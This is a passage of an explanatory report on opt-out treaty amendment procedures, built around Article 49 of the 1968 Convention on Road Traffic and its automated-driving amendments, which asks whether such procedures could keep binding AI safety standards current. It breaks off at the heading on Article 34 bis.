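# Could opt-out treaty amendments keep binding AI safety standards up to date? Lessons from the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic

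## What is tacit acceptance, and how does it differ from ratification?

Tacit acceptance is a rule under which a change to a treaty counts as accepted unless enough states object within a fixed period. Under international law, a new obligation ordinarily binds a state only once that state has declared its agreement. The most formal way to do this is ratification, the act by which a state consents to be bound by a treaty, usually after domestic approval. A government that does nothing is bound by a change under tacit acceptance, but not if the change needs ratification.

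Governments agreed to a rule of this kind in the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), which aims to make driving across borders easier and roads safer through uniform traffic rules. Its parties must keep their national rules of the road in line with the convention, and must let in foreign vehicles and drivers that meet its conditions. Much of the text describes the cars of 1968. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, and Annex 5 requires a parking brake that holds by purely mechanical means. Such rules go out of date as vehicles change, so Article 49 allows the parties to revise them without a new round of ratification. If fewer than a third of the parties object to an amendment within twelve months, it binds every party that has not refused it.

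AI poses the same problem, and the technology changes faster. A binding safety standard for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) would have to refer to particular tests, thresholds or safeguards, and developers replace their leading models within months. If every update has to be ratified first, the standard in force will tend to be written for models that developers have already retired.

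The history of the road traffic convention shows how long ratification can take. The convention needed fifteen ratifications or accessions (accession is the equivalent act by a state that did not sign). The fifteenth came in May 1976, seven and a half years after the founding conference closed, and the convention took effect a year later. By April 2026 the status page of the United Nations' *Convention on Road Traffic* showed 91 parties. The United Kingdom signed on the first day but did not ratify until March 2018. Spain and Mexico signed on the same day and had still not ratified. Procedure does not fully explain these delays, since Britain could have ratified in 1970 and governments put off treaties that they can live without. But governments can also easily put off ratifying an amendment to a technical annex.

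### One amendment, from proposal to binding rule

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) sets out the general rules on making and changing treaties. It is easily confused with the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic, which was also negotiated in Vienna, but the two have little else in common. Article 49, for example, is the amendment procedure in the road traffic convention but concerns fraud in the law-of-treaties convention. The law-of-treaties convention has been in force since January 1980, and its official English text is available as the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). The status page of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* listed 118 parties in April 2026, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Vienna Convention on the law of treaties* shows that Seychelles joined in May.

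Suppose thirty states have a treaty on cable cars that cross their borders. A treaty here means a written agreement between states that is governed by international law. Each state is a party, which means it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. (The road traffic convention uses the term Contracting Party.) The treaty requires an attendant in every cabin. Manufacturers start selling cabins that staff can supervise by camera from the ground, and one party wants to allow them.

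That party writes to the depositary, the official or body that keeps the treaty text and passes on proposals, acceptances and objections. The UN Secretary-General is depositary of the road traffic convention and of more than 500 treaties in all, according to the United Nations' *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties Handbook* (2003). The depositary can pass on a proposal quickly. The UN Economic Commission for Europe sent the Secretary-General a proposed change to the road traffic convention on 13 January 2021, and the notice to the parties, the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021), was first issued with the next day's date.

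The parties then adopt the text, which fixes its wording. By default, adoption takes the consent of every state that helped to draft the text or, at an international conference, the votes of two-thirds of the states present and voting. Adoption does not bind any state, so a country whose delegate voted for unattended cabins may still reject the new article.

Each government then takes the text home, where in many countries parliament has to approve it. A bill about cable cars may wait a long time for parliamentary time to be set aside. After approval, the government deposits an instrument of ratification with the depositary. People call both the vote and the deposit ratification, but in the law-of-treaties convention the word means only the act that establishes consent "on the international plane". If parliament has approved the treaty but the government has not deposited the instrument,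 the state has taken on no new duty towards the other parties.

The last step is entry into force, the date from which the amendment is legally binding. The parties can choose the trigger, such as a number of ratifications or a calendar date. If they choose none, the amendment enters into force only when every state that negotiated it has consented. Triggers set as a proportion of the parties have caused trouble because states keep joining treaties. If the text does not fix the date for the count, the Secretary-General uses the number of parties at the time of acceptance, a practice that UN lawyers call the "moving target". For example, if the cable-car treaty has thirty parties, a two-thirds threshold requires twenty acceptances, but if six more states join in the meantime, it requires twenty-four.

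### When a treaty has no amendment clause

Articles 39 to 41 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties set default rules for changing a treaty. The parties may amend it by agreement. Anyone who proposes a change for all the parties must notify all the contracting states, and each has a right to take part in the decision and the negotiation. Most importantly here, under Article 40 an amending agreement does not bind a party that does not join it.

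If twenty of the thirty join the cable-car amendment, those twenty apply the new text among themselves. The old rule still applies among the other ten and between the two groups. Unless it declares otherwise, a state that becomes a party later follows the amended text towards the twenty and the original towards the ten. Article 41 also allows a few parties to modify a treaty among themselves, as long as the treaty does not forbid it and the change leaves the other parties' rights and the treaty's purpose intact.

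Strictly speaking, these articles do not govern the road traffic convention. Article 4 limits the law-of-treaties convention to treaties that states conclude after it has entered into force for them, and the road traffic convention is older. This matters little in practice, because the United Nations handbook treats the amendment rules as a written version of customary law, the unwritten law that grows out of what states do and accept as binding. The rules are also only defaults that apply where a treaty has no amendment procedure of its own, and the road traffic convention has one.

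### Three questions, four kinds of procedure

Most modern treaties have their own amendment procedures, which vary widely. They can be sorted by who adopts the text, what brings it into force and whom it then binds. A single clause can rely on silence for one step and ratification for another. Under the 1999 convention against the financing of terrorism, a proposed addition to the annex counts as adopted unless a third of the parties object within 180 days. Read alone, that rule looks like tacit acceptance, but the addition enters into force only after twenty-two parties have ratified it, and it binds only parties that have ratified it.

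Under explicit acceptance, an amendment binds a state only after that state has declared that it accepts it. The 2000 convention against transnational organised crime is typical. An amendment takes effect for a party ninety days after that party deposits its ratification, and the other parties stay under the old text. The UN handbook attributes this general tendency to states' reluctance to take on changes they have not accepted. The result is fragmentation, with parties to the same treaty bound by different versions of it. In 1995 the parties to the Convention on the Rights of the Child adopted an amendment enlarging its monitoring committee from ten members to eighteen. The amendment entered into force in November 2002. By the letter of the convention, it bound only the states that had accepted it, so the committee would have had eighteen members for those states and ten for the others.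 The parties sensibly treated the amendment as binding on everyone.

Tacit acceptance with an opt-out requires a state to act only if it disagrees with an amendment. The Rotterdam Convention of 1998, on trade in hazardous chemicals, uses this procedure for most of its annexes, the technical parts of the treaty. Once the parties have adopted a new annex, each has an objection window of one year from the depositary's notice to declare that it cannot accept it. The annex then binds every party that has not objected. A party that has opted out remains in the treaty without the annex and may accept it later. Some treaties add a blocking threshold, a number or share of objections that stops the amendment for everyone. The road traffic convention sets it at one third, as do several European conventions for their technical appendices, according to the Council of Europe's note *Tacit acceptance /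 Opting out clauses* (2017).

Drafters can also treat silence as consent but let a single objection block the amendment for every party. A 1958 agreement on vehicle parts used this rule in the version printed in a 2003 United Nations handbook. If no party applying a regulation objected to a change within three months, the change became binding two months later. In 1983 the Council of Europe opened three protocols on medical supplies with a two-year period for objections. No party objected, and all three took effect on 1 January 1985. France did object to a 1998 protocol on cross-border television, which kept it out of force for every party until France dropped its objection. The protocol took effect in March 2002, about a year and a half later than it would have without the objection. The Council of Europe also calls these "opting out" clauses, which is misleading because one state's objection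 blocks the protocol for everyone. In this report, "opt-out" means only a refusal of an amendment that still binds the other parties.

Finally, a majority decision may bind every party, including those that voted against it. In the best-known case, the UN Charter, an amendment binds all members once two-thirds of the General Assembly have voted for it and two-thirds of the members have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. Treaties that set up organisations tend to have such clauses, since an organisation would struggle to operate under different rules for different members. The rule prevents fragmentation but does little to speed up amendments, because two-thirds of the governments still have to ratify.

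The cable-car amendment shows how much the four procedures differ. Suppose twenty of the thirty parties send in acceptances, two object in writing within the window and eight never answer. Suppose also that a positive majority is two-thirds and that, where opt-outs are allowed, the blocking threshold is one third.

| Procedure | Condition for entry into force | Parties under the new rule | Parties under the old rule |
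|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit acceptance | At least 20 acceptances | 20 | 10 |
| Tacit acceptance with opt-out | Fewer than 10 objections | 28 | 2 |
| Tacit acceptance, one objection blocks | No objection | 0 | 30 |
| Majority decision that binds all | At least 20 acceptances | 30 | 0 |

If only nineteen parties had sent in acceptances, explicit acceptance and the majority rule would both have left all thirty under the old text. The opt-out procedure would still have bound twenty-eight, even if the two objecting parties had been the only ones to respond.

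### Why silence can bind a state

Article 11 of the law-of-treaties convention lists the ways a state may consent to a treaty, including signature, accession and "any other means if so agreed". The Council of Europe concludes that international law does not require states to consent expressly. Shipping lawyers have long accepted this view, and Abashidze, in *The Mandatory Nature of International Maritime Organization Conventions*, calls the principle of tacit acceptance a key mechanism of the UN's shipping agency. The law-of-treaties convention also treats silence as acceptance in some cases. When a state joins a treaty with a reservation, a statement that excludes or modifies some provision for that state, any other party that has not objected within twelve months normally counts as having accepted the reservation. And when the parties to a treaty intend to give a right to a state outside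 it, Article 36 normally presumes that the state agrees until it indicates otherwise.

Under Article 35 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state outside a treaty takes on an obligation under it only by accepting that obligation expressly and in writing. Tacit acceptance can therefore bind only states that are already parties, and their real consent came when they joined. Every party to the road traffic convention accepted its amendment procedure, Article 49, when it ratified or acceded.

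Governments disagree about how far that earlier consent extends to later amendments. A parliament that approved the cable-car treaty did so without seeing amendments proposed in the following decade. In 1988 legal experts at the Council of Europe considered adding tacit acceptance clauses to the organisation's standard treaty language. Several delegations stressed how extraordinary such procedures were, and opposition from some member states kept the clauses out. The Council of Europe note partly addresses the concern about parliaments. A government whose law requires parliamentary approval can still seek it and deposit a formal acceptance, as Belgium, Cyprus, France, Italy and the Netherlands did for the medical protocols, although silence would have sufficed. But a government that needs more time has to object before the deadline. If it misses the deadline, it can escape the amendment on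 the ground that it broke its own treaty-making rules, but only if the breach was manifest and the rule was of fundamental importance.

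## How does Article 49 amend the road traffic treaty, step by step?

Article 49 of the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic sets out the amendment procedure in six paragraphs. A proposed amendment can enter into force for every party that did not object, go to a conference of states, or fail. The outcome depends on how many governments write to the Secretary-General within twelve months and what position they take.

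### The proposal

Under the United Nations text of the treaty, any party may propose an amendment once the convention has been in force for a year, as it had been by May 1978. The proposing government sends the wording and an explanatory memorandum to the Secretary-General, who circulates the proposal to all the parties. Other states entitled to join the convention also receive the text but have no say at this stage.

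Article 49 does not require the parties to meet or vote to adopt a text before the Secretary-General circulates it, so in law a single government could start the process with wording that no other government has seen. In practice, governments first agree the wording in the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, which works under the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) in Geneva. UNECE staff then forward the text to the Secretary-General. Amendments to the Convention on Road Signs and Signals, a sister treaty that opened for signature on the same day in 1968, follow the same route under a matching procedure in its Article 41. Lithuania and Luxembourg proposed changes to that treaty, the forum adopted them, and UNECE sent them to the Secretary-General in April 2025, according to the United Nations' *Proposal of Amendments to the Convention* (2025).

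Governments outside the forum can read in the explanatory memorandum what they will be accepting if they do nothing. UNECE's *Report of the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety* (2020) contains a memorandum that seven governments, including France, Russia and Sweden, wrote for an amendment on automated driving. Its nine short paragraphs explain what each condition in the new article means and which duties the article leaves to national law.

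The twelve months start when the Secretary-General circulates the proposed text, and there is no fixed deadline for doing so. The automated driving proposal went out a day after it arrived, while the road signs proposal took four weeks.

### Twelve months to reply, six months to wait

Within the twelve months, each party may tell the Secretary-General that it accepts the amendment, rejects it, or wants a conference to consider it, or it may stay silent. The Secretary-General must inform all the parties of every reply. Finland accepted the automated driving amendment on 18 November 2021, and the notice went out four days later. Governments can therefore follow the count while they still have time to change it.

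If fewer than one third of the parties have rejected the amendment or asked for a conference when the window closes, the amendment counts as accepted. Six months later it enters into force for every party that did neither. Asking for a conference therefore has the same effect as rejecting the amendment, even though a government that asks for one may like the idea and dislike only the wording.

For example, the Secretary-General circulated a set of changes proposed by Italy on 9 August 2023, and no party had rejected them when the window closed on 9 August 2024. A week later, the United Nations informed the parties that the changes would bind all of them from 9 February 2025 (*Acceptance of Amendments to Articles 25 bis and 32*, 2024). Because the periods are fixed, governments can work out when an amendment would take effect long before the count of rejections is final. While the window for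 the automated driving amendment was still open, the British government told Parliament in the Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) that it expected the change to take effect on 14 July 2022. If an amendment needs ratification, governments can't work out the date until enough of them have ratified it.

A party that objects to an amendment stays in the treaty under the old rule. Suppose the parties changed the parking-brake rule in Annex 5 so that hydraulic pressure could hold the brake instead of a mechanical device. Parties that accepted the change or stayed silent would have to admit foreign cars with hydraulic parking brakes that met the other conditions. They could still require mechanical ones on cars registered at home, because Annex 5 allows each party to set stricter rules for its own vehicles. An objector could also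 admit the foreign cars, since Article 3 allows parties to admit vehicles that fall short of the convention's conditions, so in this example objecting only preserves the right to turn them away at the border.

At any time after the window closes, an objector may notify the Secretary-General that it accepts the amendment, which then binds it six months after the notice arrives. Some governments object because they need more time. The Netherlands rejected changes to the road signs convention in November 2025 because its constitutional approval would take longer than twelve months, according to the United Nations' *Netherlands (Kingdom of the): Notification of Non-Acceptance* (2025). The United Nations' *Chile* (2025) records a second rejection in December. The changes were due to enter into force on 12 November 2026 for every party except these two, according to the United Nations' *Acceptation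 d'amendements à la Convention* (2026). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendments to the 1968 Convention on Road Signs and Signals* gives no starting date for any part of the Dutch kingdom. Article 49 has an equivalent rule for the road traffic treaty, so a Dutch government that had objected to an amendment could opt in with one letter once it had finished its approval.

A party that stayed silent has no matching right to opt out after the window closes. Under Article 49, it can only propose a further amendment and try to persuade the others.

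### What the thresholds mean for 91 parties

The United Nations status page lists 91 parties, so thirty objections are "less than one-third" of them. Stopping an amendment therefore takes thirty-one. One accession can change that number. Without Andorra, the latest state to join, there would be 90 parties and thirty objections would be enough. The number would stay at thirty-one with 92 or 93 parties and rise to thirty-two with 94. Article 49 does not set a date for counting the parties, so an accession during the window could matter in a close case.

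If the objectors do reach a third, the amendment may still go to a conference. Let N be the number of parties, R the number that reject, C the number that ask for a conference and A the number that accept in writing. The rules are then:

- The amendment is accepted if R + C is less than N/3.
- The Secretary-General must call a conference if R + C is at least N/3, R is less than N/2, and A + C is at least N/3 and no fewer than ten.
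- In every other case the amendment counts as rejected.

The minimum of ten matters only if the convention has 27 parties or fewer. With 91 parties, a conference requires at least 31 objections, no more than 45 of them outright rejections, and at least 31 parties that accept the amendment or ask for a conference.

| Reject | Ask for a conference | Accept in writing | Silent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
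| 30 | 0 | 0 | 61 | In force for 61 parties |
| 31 | 0 | 0 | 60 | Rejected |
| 31 | 0 | 25 | 35 | Rejected |
| 31 | 0 | 31 | 29 | Conference |
| 20 | 15 | 20 | 36 | Conference |
| 0 | 31 | 0 | 60 | Conference |
| 46 | 0 | 45 | 0 | Rejected |

If twenty parties reject an amendment, fifteen request a conference and twenty accept it, thirty-five parties have objected, which stops the amendment. The Secretary-General must still call a conference, because only twenty parties have rejected the amendment outright and thirty-five have either accepted it or requested a conference. If thirty-one parties reject it, none request a conference and twenty-five accept it, the proposal fails, because twenty-five is six short of the number needed for a conference.

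Silence helps an amendment pass, because only objections count towards the third needed to block it. If the amendment is blocked, silence does not help to bring about a conference, because only written replies count towards one. If thirty of ninety-one parties reject an amendment and the rest stay silent, it binds the sixty-one silent parties. If one more party rejects it, the amendment fails for everyone, and too few parties have replied for a conference.

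Supporters who expect strong opposition should therefore send written acceptances. Finland, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands did so for the automated driving amendment. Their acceptances did not affect the result, since the amendment would have bound them anyway, but they would have counted towards calling a conference if more countries had objected.

A request for a conference counts towards both the third of parties needed to stop the amendment and the third needed to convene a conference. Thirty-one parties that would accept different wording can therefore force a negotiation on their own. If thirty-one parties simply reject the amendment, it fails without a conference only if fewer than thirty-one others expressly accept it. Asking for a conference carries a risk, however. If only thirty parties ask for one and nobody else objects, no conference takes place, the amendment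 enters into force for the other sixty-one, and the thirty remain under the old rule until they opt in.

### The conference

The Secretary-General must invite to the conference every state entitled to join the convention, including about a hundred members of the United Nations that have not joined. Invited states may submit proposals until six months before the conference opens, and the Secretary-General must circulate them at least three months before it opens. The conference can therefore consider far more than the amendment that led to it.

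An amendment passes if two-thirds of the states represented at the conference vote for it, including two-thirds of the parties represented there. Suppose 120 states attend, of which 75 are parties. The amendment needs 80 votes, at least 50 of them from parties. If all 75 parties vote in favour but only four other states do, it fails by one vote. States with no duties under the convention can therefore defeat a change that every party at the conference wants. Abstaining has the same effect as voting against, because the majority is a share of all the states represented.

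After the conference votes, silence again counts as acceptance. The Secretary-General notifies the parties that the conference has adopted the amendment, and twelve months later it enters into force for every party that has not rejected it by then. A government that rejected the original proposal must reject again to avoid being bound, because its first rejection does not carry over to the conference text. Rejections can no longer block the amendment for other parties. If 60 of the 91 parties rejected it, it would still bind the other 31. A party that has rejected the amendment may accept it later, on much the same terms as after the first window.

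The conference route takes at least thirty months from circulation to entry into force, compared with eighteen when the first window is enough. The first window lasts twelve months, invited states must then be able to submit proposals at least six months before the conference opens, and the final window lasts another twelve months. No amendment listed on the United Nations status page has needed a conference.

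Under the last paragraph of Article 49, a proposed amendment counts as rejected if the parties neither accept it by silence nor meet the conditions for a conference. Nothing in the article prevents a party from proposing the same text again immediately.

### One route for articles and annexes

The road traffic convention uses the same amendment procedure for its main text and its annexes, whereas many treaties have an easier procedure for annexes. Article 2 makes the seven annexes "integral parts" of the convention, and Article 49 covers amendments to the convention as a whole. Italy's proposal changed two articles and two annexes together, with a single response period for all the changes.

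The parties can therefore change a basic rule, such as the requirement that every moving vehicle have a driver, as easily as the size of the letters on a car's country sign. Even a trivial correction to an annex takes the full eighteen months. Nothing in the text exempts Article 49 from its own procedure, so the parties could in principle raise the blocking threshold by staying silent. However, a party that objected would still be bound by the old version, and the treaty has no rule for applying two thresholds at once.

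### Leaving the convention

A party may withdraw from ("denounce") the convention by writing to the Secretary-General. Under Article 50, the withdrawal takes effect one year after the notice arrives. An amendment takes eighteen months from circulation to entry into force, so a state can leave before an unwanted change begins only if its notice arrives within six months of circulation. For Italy's proposal, notice had to arrive by 9 February 2024, halfway through the objection window.

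A state that dislikes an amendment has little reason to leave the treaty, since it can object and stay in. Withdrawal would matter more to a government that let the window close, perhaps because it took office too late to object. If a state had given notice of withdrawal the day after Italy's window closed, it would have left in August 2025, after being bound by the new rules for six months. It would also have given up the whole convention, including the right to have its drivers and vehicles admitted abroad, because Article 50 does not allow a party to withdraw from a single amendment. The United Nations status page lists no denunciation by any party.

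### Reservations

Article 54 lets a state make written reservations to any part of the convention and its annexes, and withdraw them at any time. When a state excludes a provision, that provision also stops applying to the other parties in their dealings with that state. Many parties use a separate clause of the same article to opt out of Article 52, which lets one party take a dispute over the convention to the International Court of Justice. Others exclude traffic rules. Norway, for example, is not bound by the rule that drivers must be able to control their vehicles at all times.

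Article 54, which governs reservations, makes no exception for Article 49, so a state could try to join the convention with a reservation rejecting amendment by silence. That reservation might violate the general rule against reservations that defeat a treaty's object and purpose. None of the reservations on the convention's status page concerns Article 49.

Parties also make reservations to amendments. In 1993 Finland accepted a large package and announced that, once the package had been adopted, it would exclude three provisions under Article 54. In July 2024 it accepted Italy's proposal but declared that a clause on red warning lamps would not bind it. The Secretary-General still reported in August that no party had rejected the amendments. Finland's statement was evidently not treated as a rejection, so a reservation does not count toward the third of parties needed to block an amendment.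 If forty parties accepted a package and each made a reservation to the same clause, that clause would, on this approach, still enter into force for the other fifty-one. Governments that want to stop a clause for everyone have to reject it. Several parties have rejected single provisions of a package while accepting the rest, although Article 49 does not mention partial rejection.

A reservation can also outlast the provision it was made against. When an amendment moved a rule on the size of country signs to another paragraph, Finland notified the Secretary-General that its old reservation would apply to the new paragraph.

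The Secretary-General has also accepted reservations that states sent after depositing their ratification or accession. Belgium ratified in November 1988, sent reservations to two traffic rules the following May, and had them accepted that October after no state objected within ninety days. Finland discovered in 1993 that it had left its country-sign reservation out of the papers for its 1985 ratification. The Secretary-General circulated the missing text and accepted it when no state objected within ninety days. Honduras joined in February 2020 and had its reservations accepted a year later after no other party objected. A government that has missed the window for an amendment could try the same approach, but success would depend on no other party objecting.

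## What has the procedure produced since 1992, and who has objected?

The parties could propose amendments from May 1978, but the UN status page lists none until March 1992. Since then the Secretary-General has circulated six packages. All six passed without a conference, and each entered into force eighteen months after circulation.

| Circulated | In force | Proposer | Subject | Refusals on record |
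|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March 1992 | 3 September 1993 | Poland | Traffic rules, lamps, inspections, driving permits | Denmark, Norway and Sweden rejected parts; Finland and Germany made reservations |
| 28 September 2004 | 28 March 2006 | Russia | Phones, cycling, tunnels, number plates, driving permits | None |
| 23 September 2014 | 23 March 2016 | Not named on the status page | Articles 8 and 39 | None |
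| 19 March 2015 | 19 September 2016 | Belgium | Annex 2 (registration numbers) | None |
| 14 January 2021 | 14 July 2022 | Not named on the status page | Article 1 and new Article 34 bis | None |
| 9 August 2023 | 9 February 2025 | Italy | Articles 25 bis and 32, Annexes 1 and 5 | No rejections; Finland excluded one clause |

Most of this record comes from the United Nations status page, but Belgium's name comes from *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (2016), an entry in the Tractatenblad, the official Dutch treaty series. The 2014 and 2021 packages both concerned automated driving.

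A note on the status page gives 3 March 1993 as the day the Secretary-General circulated Poland's proposal, but the correct date is 3 March 1992. The notice itself, C.N.19.1992, is dated 3 March 1992, and Tractatenblad's *Verdrag inzake het wegverkeer* (1997) gives the same date. The note also quotes replies that Denmark, Finland and Norway sent in February 1993, and it has the amendments entering into force on 3 September 1993, eighteen months after the correct date. Poland's proposed changes to a 1971 European agreement that supplements the convention followed the same interval. Another entry in the Tractatenblad has them going out on 28 February 1992 and taking effect on 28 August 1993.

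The Dutch Treaty Database listed no seventh package of amendments in October 2026, but governments are working on one. AAMVA, the association of North American motor vehicle authorities, advises an informal group drafting changes to Article 41, on driving permits (AAMVA, 2026).

### The refusals of 1993

Poland's package changed rules throughout the convention. It required drivers and passengers to wear seat belts in cars that had them, introduced regular inspections of buses and heavy lorries, and obliged every party to set speed limits on all its roads. It also rewrote the articles on lamps. The convention had about 45 parties at the time, so about fifteen objections would have stopped the package. Five European governments objected, each to only part of it.

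Four of the five objected to a rule in the new Article 25 that required drivers joining a motorway to give way to the traffic already on it. Norway wanted to keep its "zip-fastener" principle, under which cars from the two streams take turns. In its letter, Norway wrongly described the proposed rule as giving priority to vehicles entering the motorway, but the Secretary-General still recorded the rejection. Sweden rejected the rule without giving a reason. Denmark rejected it along with provisions on fog lamps, daytime lights and the numbering of entries on driving permits. Finland accepted the package but announced a reservation to the motorway rule and to two others, on giving way outside intersections and on the lamps that motorcycles must show by day.

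Because these governments could refuse individual provisions, Norway accepted the seat-belt and inspection rules while keeping its own merging rule. The refusals caused little trouble for the other parties, since drivers follow the rules of the country they are in. A Polish driver in Norway, for example, merges in turn instead of giving way. Denmark's refusal of the permit numbering could cause more trouble, because foreign police have to read Danish permits.

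Germany approved the package with eight reservations. In the first, it kept the right to leave some categories of road without a speed limit. Others covered the layout of registration certificates, red lights on the front of vehicles such as school buses, and the right to let people drive certain vehicles without a permit. On 30 November 1993, less than three months after the amendments took effect, Germany withdrew its reservation to a rule about entering level crossings. The status page lists no other withdrawal from this set of refusals.

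Finland and Germany spoke of reservations, but the United Nations, as depositary, grouped them with the three governments that had rejected provisions. All five were bound only by the amendments they had not rejected. In 2024, however, the United Nations did not count Finland's exclusion of the clause on red warning lamps as a rejection, so it has treated much the same act in two ways. There have been so few objections that this difference has never affected whether an amendment passed.

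Governments still use reservations to accept amendments only in part. In May 2026 Switzerland accepted the new version of the sister convention on road signs with reservations, including one about which vehicles count as mopeds, according to the United Nations' *Switzerland* (2026). States that join late can do the same with old amendments. When the United Kingdom ratified the road traffic convention in 2018, it excluded the duty to use headlamps in lit tunnels and four paragraphs on lamps, all of which came from the Polish package.

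An amendment can also make an earlier reservation unnecessary. Switzerland had entered a reservation so that it could let cyclists and motorcyclists overtake a line of cars on the right. The 2004 package allowed each country to let cyclists and moped riders pass slow or stationary vehicles on that side, and Switzerland withdrew its reservation from 28 March 2006, the day the package took effect.

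### Agreement before circulation

No party has rejected any part of an amendment to the road traffic convention since 1993. This is probably because governments had settled the text of the 2004 package among themselves before the Secretary-General sent it out. The wording may also have helped, though probably less, since several provisions left the choice to national law. The size of the packages does not explain the lack of rejections, because the 2004 package was also wide-ranging.

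They do this in the Global Forum for Road Traffic Safety, which UN documents call WP.1. According to UNECE (2017), it goes back to a 1950 ad hoc group on preventing road accidents and became a standing working party in 1988. It usually meets twice a year. Its tasks include keeping the 1968 conventions up to date, and much of the time it takes to make an amendment is spent there.

Russia formally proposed the 2004 package, but WP.1 had already adopted the text. UNECE's *Proposals for amendments to the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2004), dated 5 January 2004, contains the adopted wording and a reason for each change. Several of the problems it addressed were years old by then. Serious accidents in European road tunnels in 1999 and 2001 had shown the danger of drivers acting wrongly, so the package allowed them to stop in tunnels only in an emergency or danger. Fraudulent international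 driving permits were on sale on the internet, so the package made permits valid only together with the domestic licence behind them. It also let countries put their country code on the number plate, which the European Union already recognised but Article 37 did not yet allow.

The Secretary-General circulated the text almost nine months later, on 28 September 2004. The tunnel rule took effect in March 2006, about seven years after the first of those accidents, and the Article 49 procedure took a year and a half of that. Governments had another five years, until March 2011, to start issuing driving permits in the new format.

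WP.1 prefers to decide by consensus, so a government that dislikes a text has a chance to get it changed before any objection window opens. But under an early version of its rules, UNECE's *Rules of Procedure of the Working Party on Road Traffic Safety*, parties to the 1968 conventions that were not members of the commission took part only in a consultative capacity. Of the 91 parties now on the status page, 42 are outside the commission, including Brazil, Nigeria and Viet Nam. Together, these 42 could block any amendment, but none of them has ever rejected one.

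UNECE's *Terms of reference and rules of procedure of the Global Forum* (2018) contains a proposal from Austria, Italy and Japan to change this. Parties from outside the region would become full participants if the commission's transport committee agreed. If consensus failed on a treaty amendment, the parties to that treaty would decide by majority, with at least a third of them present.

Chile raised the same problem in December 2025, when it rejected the new version of the road signs convention, to which it is a party. UNECE had discussed the text at length, but Chile is not a member and complained, according to the United Nations notice of the rejection, that nobody had invited it to the technical discussions. UNECE describes WP.1 as open to every country, so Chile could probably have attended, but an open meeting in Geneva is of limited use to a government that does not know what will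 be discussed. Chile also objected to particular signs, and thought that thinner arrows on the priority sign would make the duty to give way less clear to drivers.

Chile's first objection was to the procedure. The proposal replaced the whole text, and Chile doubted that an amendment clause could be used that way. It argued that states should negotiate a new treaty instead. The amendment went through anyway. The clause does not limit the size of an amendment, but Chile's complaint has some force, because a government with one year to reply can study a changed paragraph much more closely than a whole new treaty.

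### Was the procedure the bottleneck?

Six packages in more than thirty years is slow for a procedure that can deliver an amendment in eighteen months. The Secretary-General circulated the second package twelve and a half years after the first, and the third ten years after that. An amendment was pending for only about eight of the thirty-three years from March 1992 to February 2025.

Article 49 didn't require the parties to wait. It doesn't bar them from running several proposals at once, and they have done so. The Secretary-General circulated Belgium's proposal in March 2015, while the window for the 2014 package was still open. Even by sending out one package at a time, each as soon as the last had entered into force, the parties could have completed more than twenty by 2025.

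Part of the explanation is that governments did not want many changes. Most rules of the road go out of date slowly, and the convention leaves a good deal to national law. Some of the 2004 package brought the treaty into line with what countries already did. A country that can change its own law first has little reason to hurry an amendment.

Weak demand cannot be the whole explanation, because some requests have waited a long time. According to UNECE, WP.1's secretary was already reporting progress in 2018 on matching the convention's lighting rules with the UN's technical regulations for vehicles. Italy's proposed changes to the article on lamps were circulated in August 2023. If they grew out of that work, preparing them took about three times as long as the procedure that followed. By October 2025, eight months after Italy's changes took effect, the car makers' association OICA had identified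 more provisions that needed updating to match recent lighting regulations. GlobalAutoRegs' *Summary of requested changes to Vienna Convention* (2025) records that the UN's lighting experts asked their secretariat to find a way to tell WP.1 about them.

Most of the delay came before circulation, in drafting and reaching agreement, which counting silence as acceptance cannot speed up. The fixed eighteen months are a greater burden for small changes. Belgium's proposal changed one sentence to allow registration numbers made up only of letters, and after circulation it took as long as Poland's overhaul of the whole convention.

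The silence rule affected how many states each amendment bound. Switzerland is the only party on record as having accepted Belgium's change in writing, yet the change bound all of the more than seventy parties. If explicit acceptance had been required and no other state had written, nearly every party would have stayed under the old wording. More governments would presumably have written if they had needed to, but in each one an official, and perhaps parliament, would first have had to consider the matter.

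## How did treaty rules cope with automated driving?

Two of the six packages, from 2014 and 2021, dealt with automated driving. They are the closest parallel to the problem of AI in the convention's history, because machines had begun to do something the drafters assumed only people would do.

Two rules in Article 8 depend on that assumption: every moving vehicle must have a driver, and drivers must be able to control their vehicles at all times. A car that steers or brakes by itself may break the second rule, and an empty car also breaks the first. Governments dealt with self-steering cars by amending Article 8, in force since March 2016, and with empty cars by adding Article 34 bis, in force since July 2022.

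### Systems that a driver can override

Doubts about the control rule began with driver assistance systems. By 2012 WP.1, the forum where governments draft changes to the convention, had a paper on these systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic*, a page in an online archive of vehicle-regulation documents. By June 2013 there were three rival texts. Germany had written one, the car makers' association OICA had offered a similar one, and Belgium, France, Italy, Sweden and the United States had written the third, although the United States belongs only to the older 1949 road traffic convention. The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), a UNECE body that writes technical rules for vehicles, asked Germany and OICA to merge their texts.

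In January 2014 Germany joined Austria, Belgium, France and Italy in a single proposal, and WP.1 agreed an amendment that spring. Tractatenblad (2016) lists the same five governments as its formal proposers. The Secretary-General circulated the amendment in September 2014.

The amendment added a paragraph 5 bis to Article 8. A system that influences the driving of a vehicle now satisfies the control rule if it meets international regulations on how vehicles are built and used, or if the driver can override it or switch it off. IOL's *Cars could be driving solo soon* reported at the time that a driver still had to be present and able to take the wheel at any moment. A car could therefore steer itself, for example along a motorway, but only with someone in the driver's seat.

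The change took about four years from the 2012 paper to entry into force. Governments took roughly two years to agree on a text, and the Secretary-General circulated it about half a year later. The remaining eighteen months were the fixed periods set by Article 49.

### Article 34 bis and the empty driver's seat

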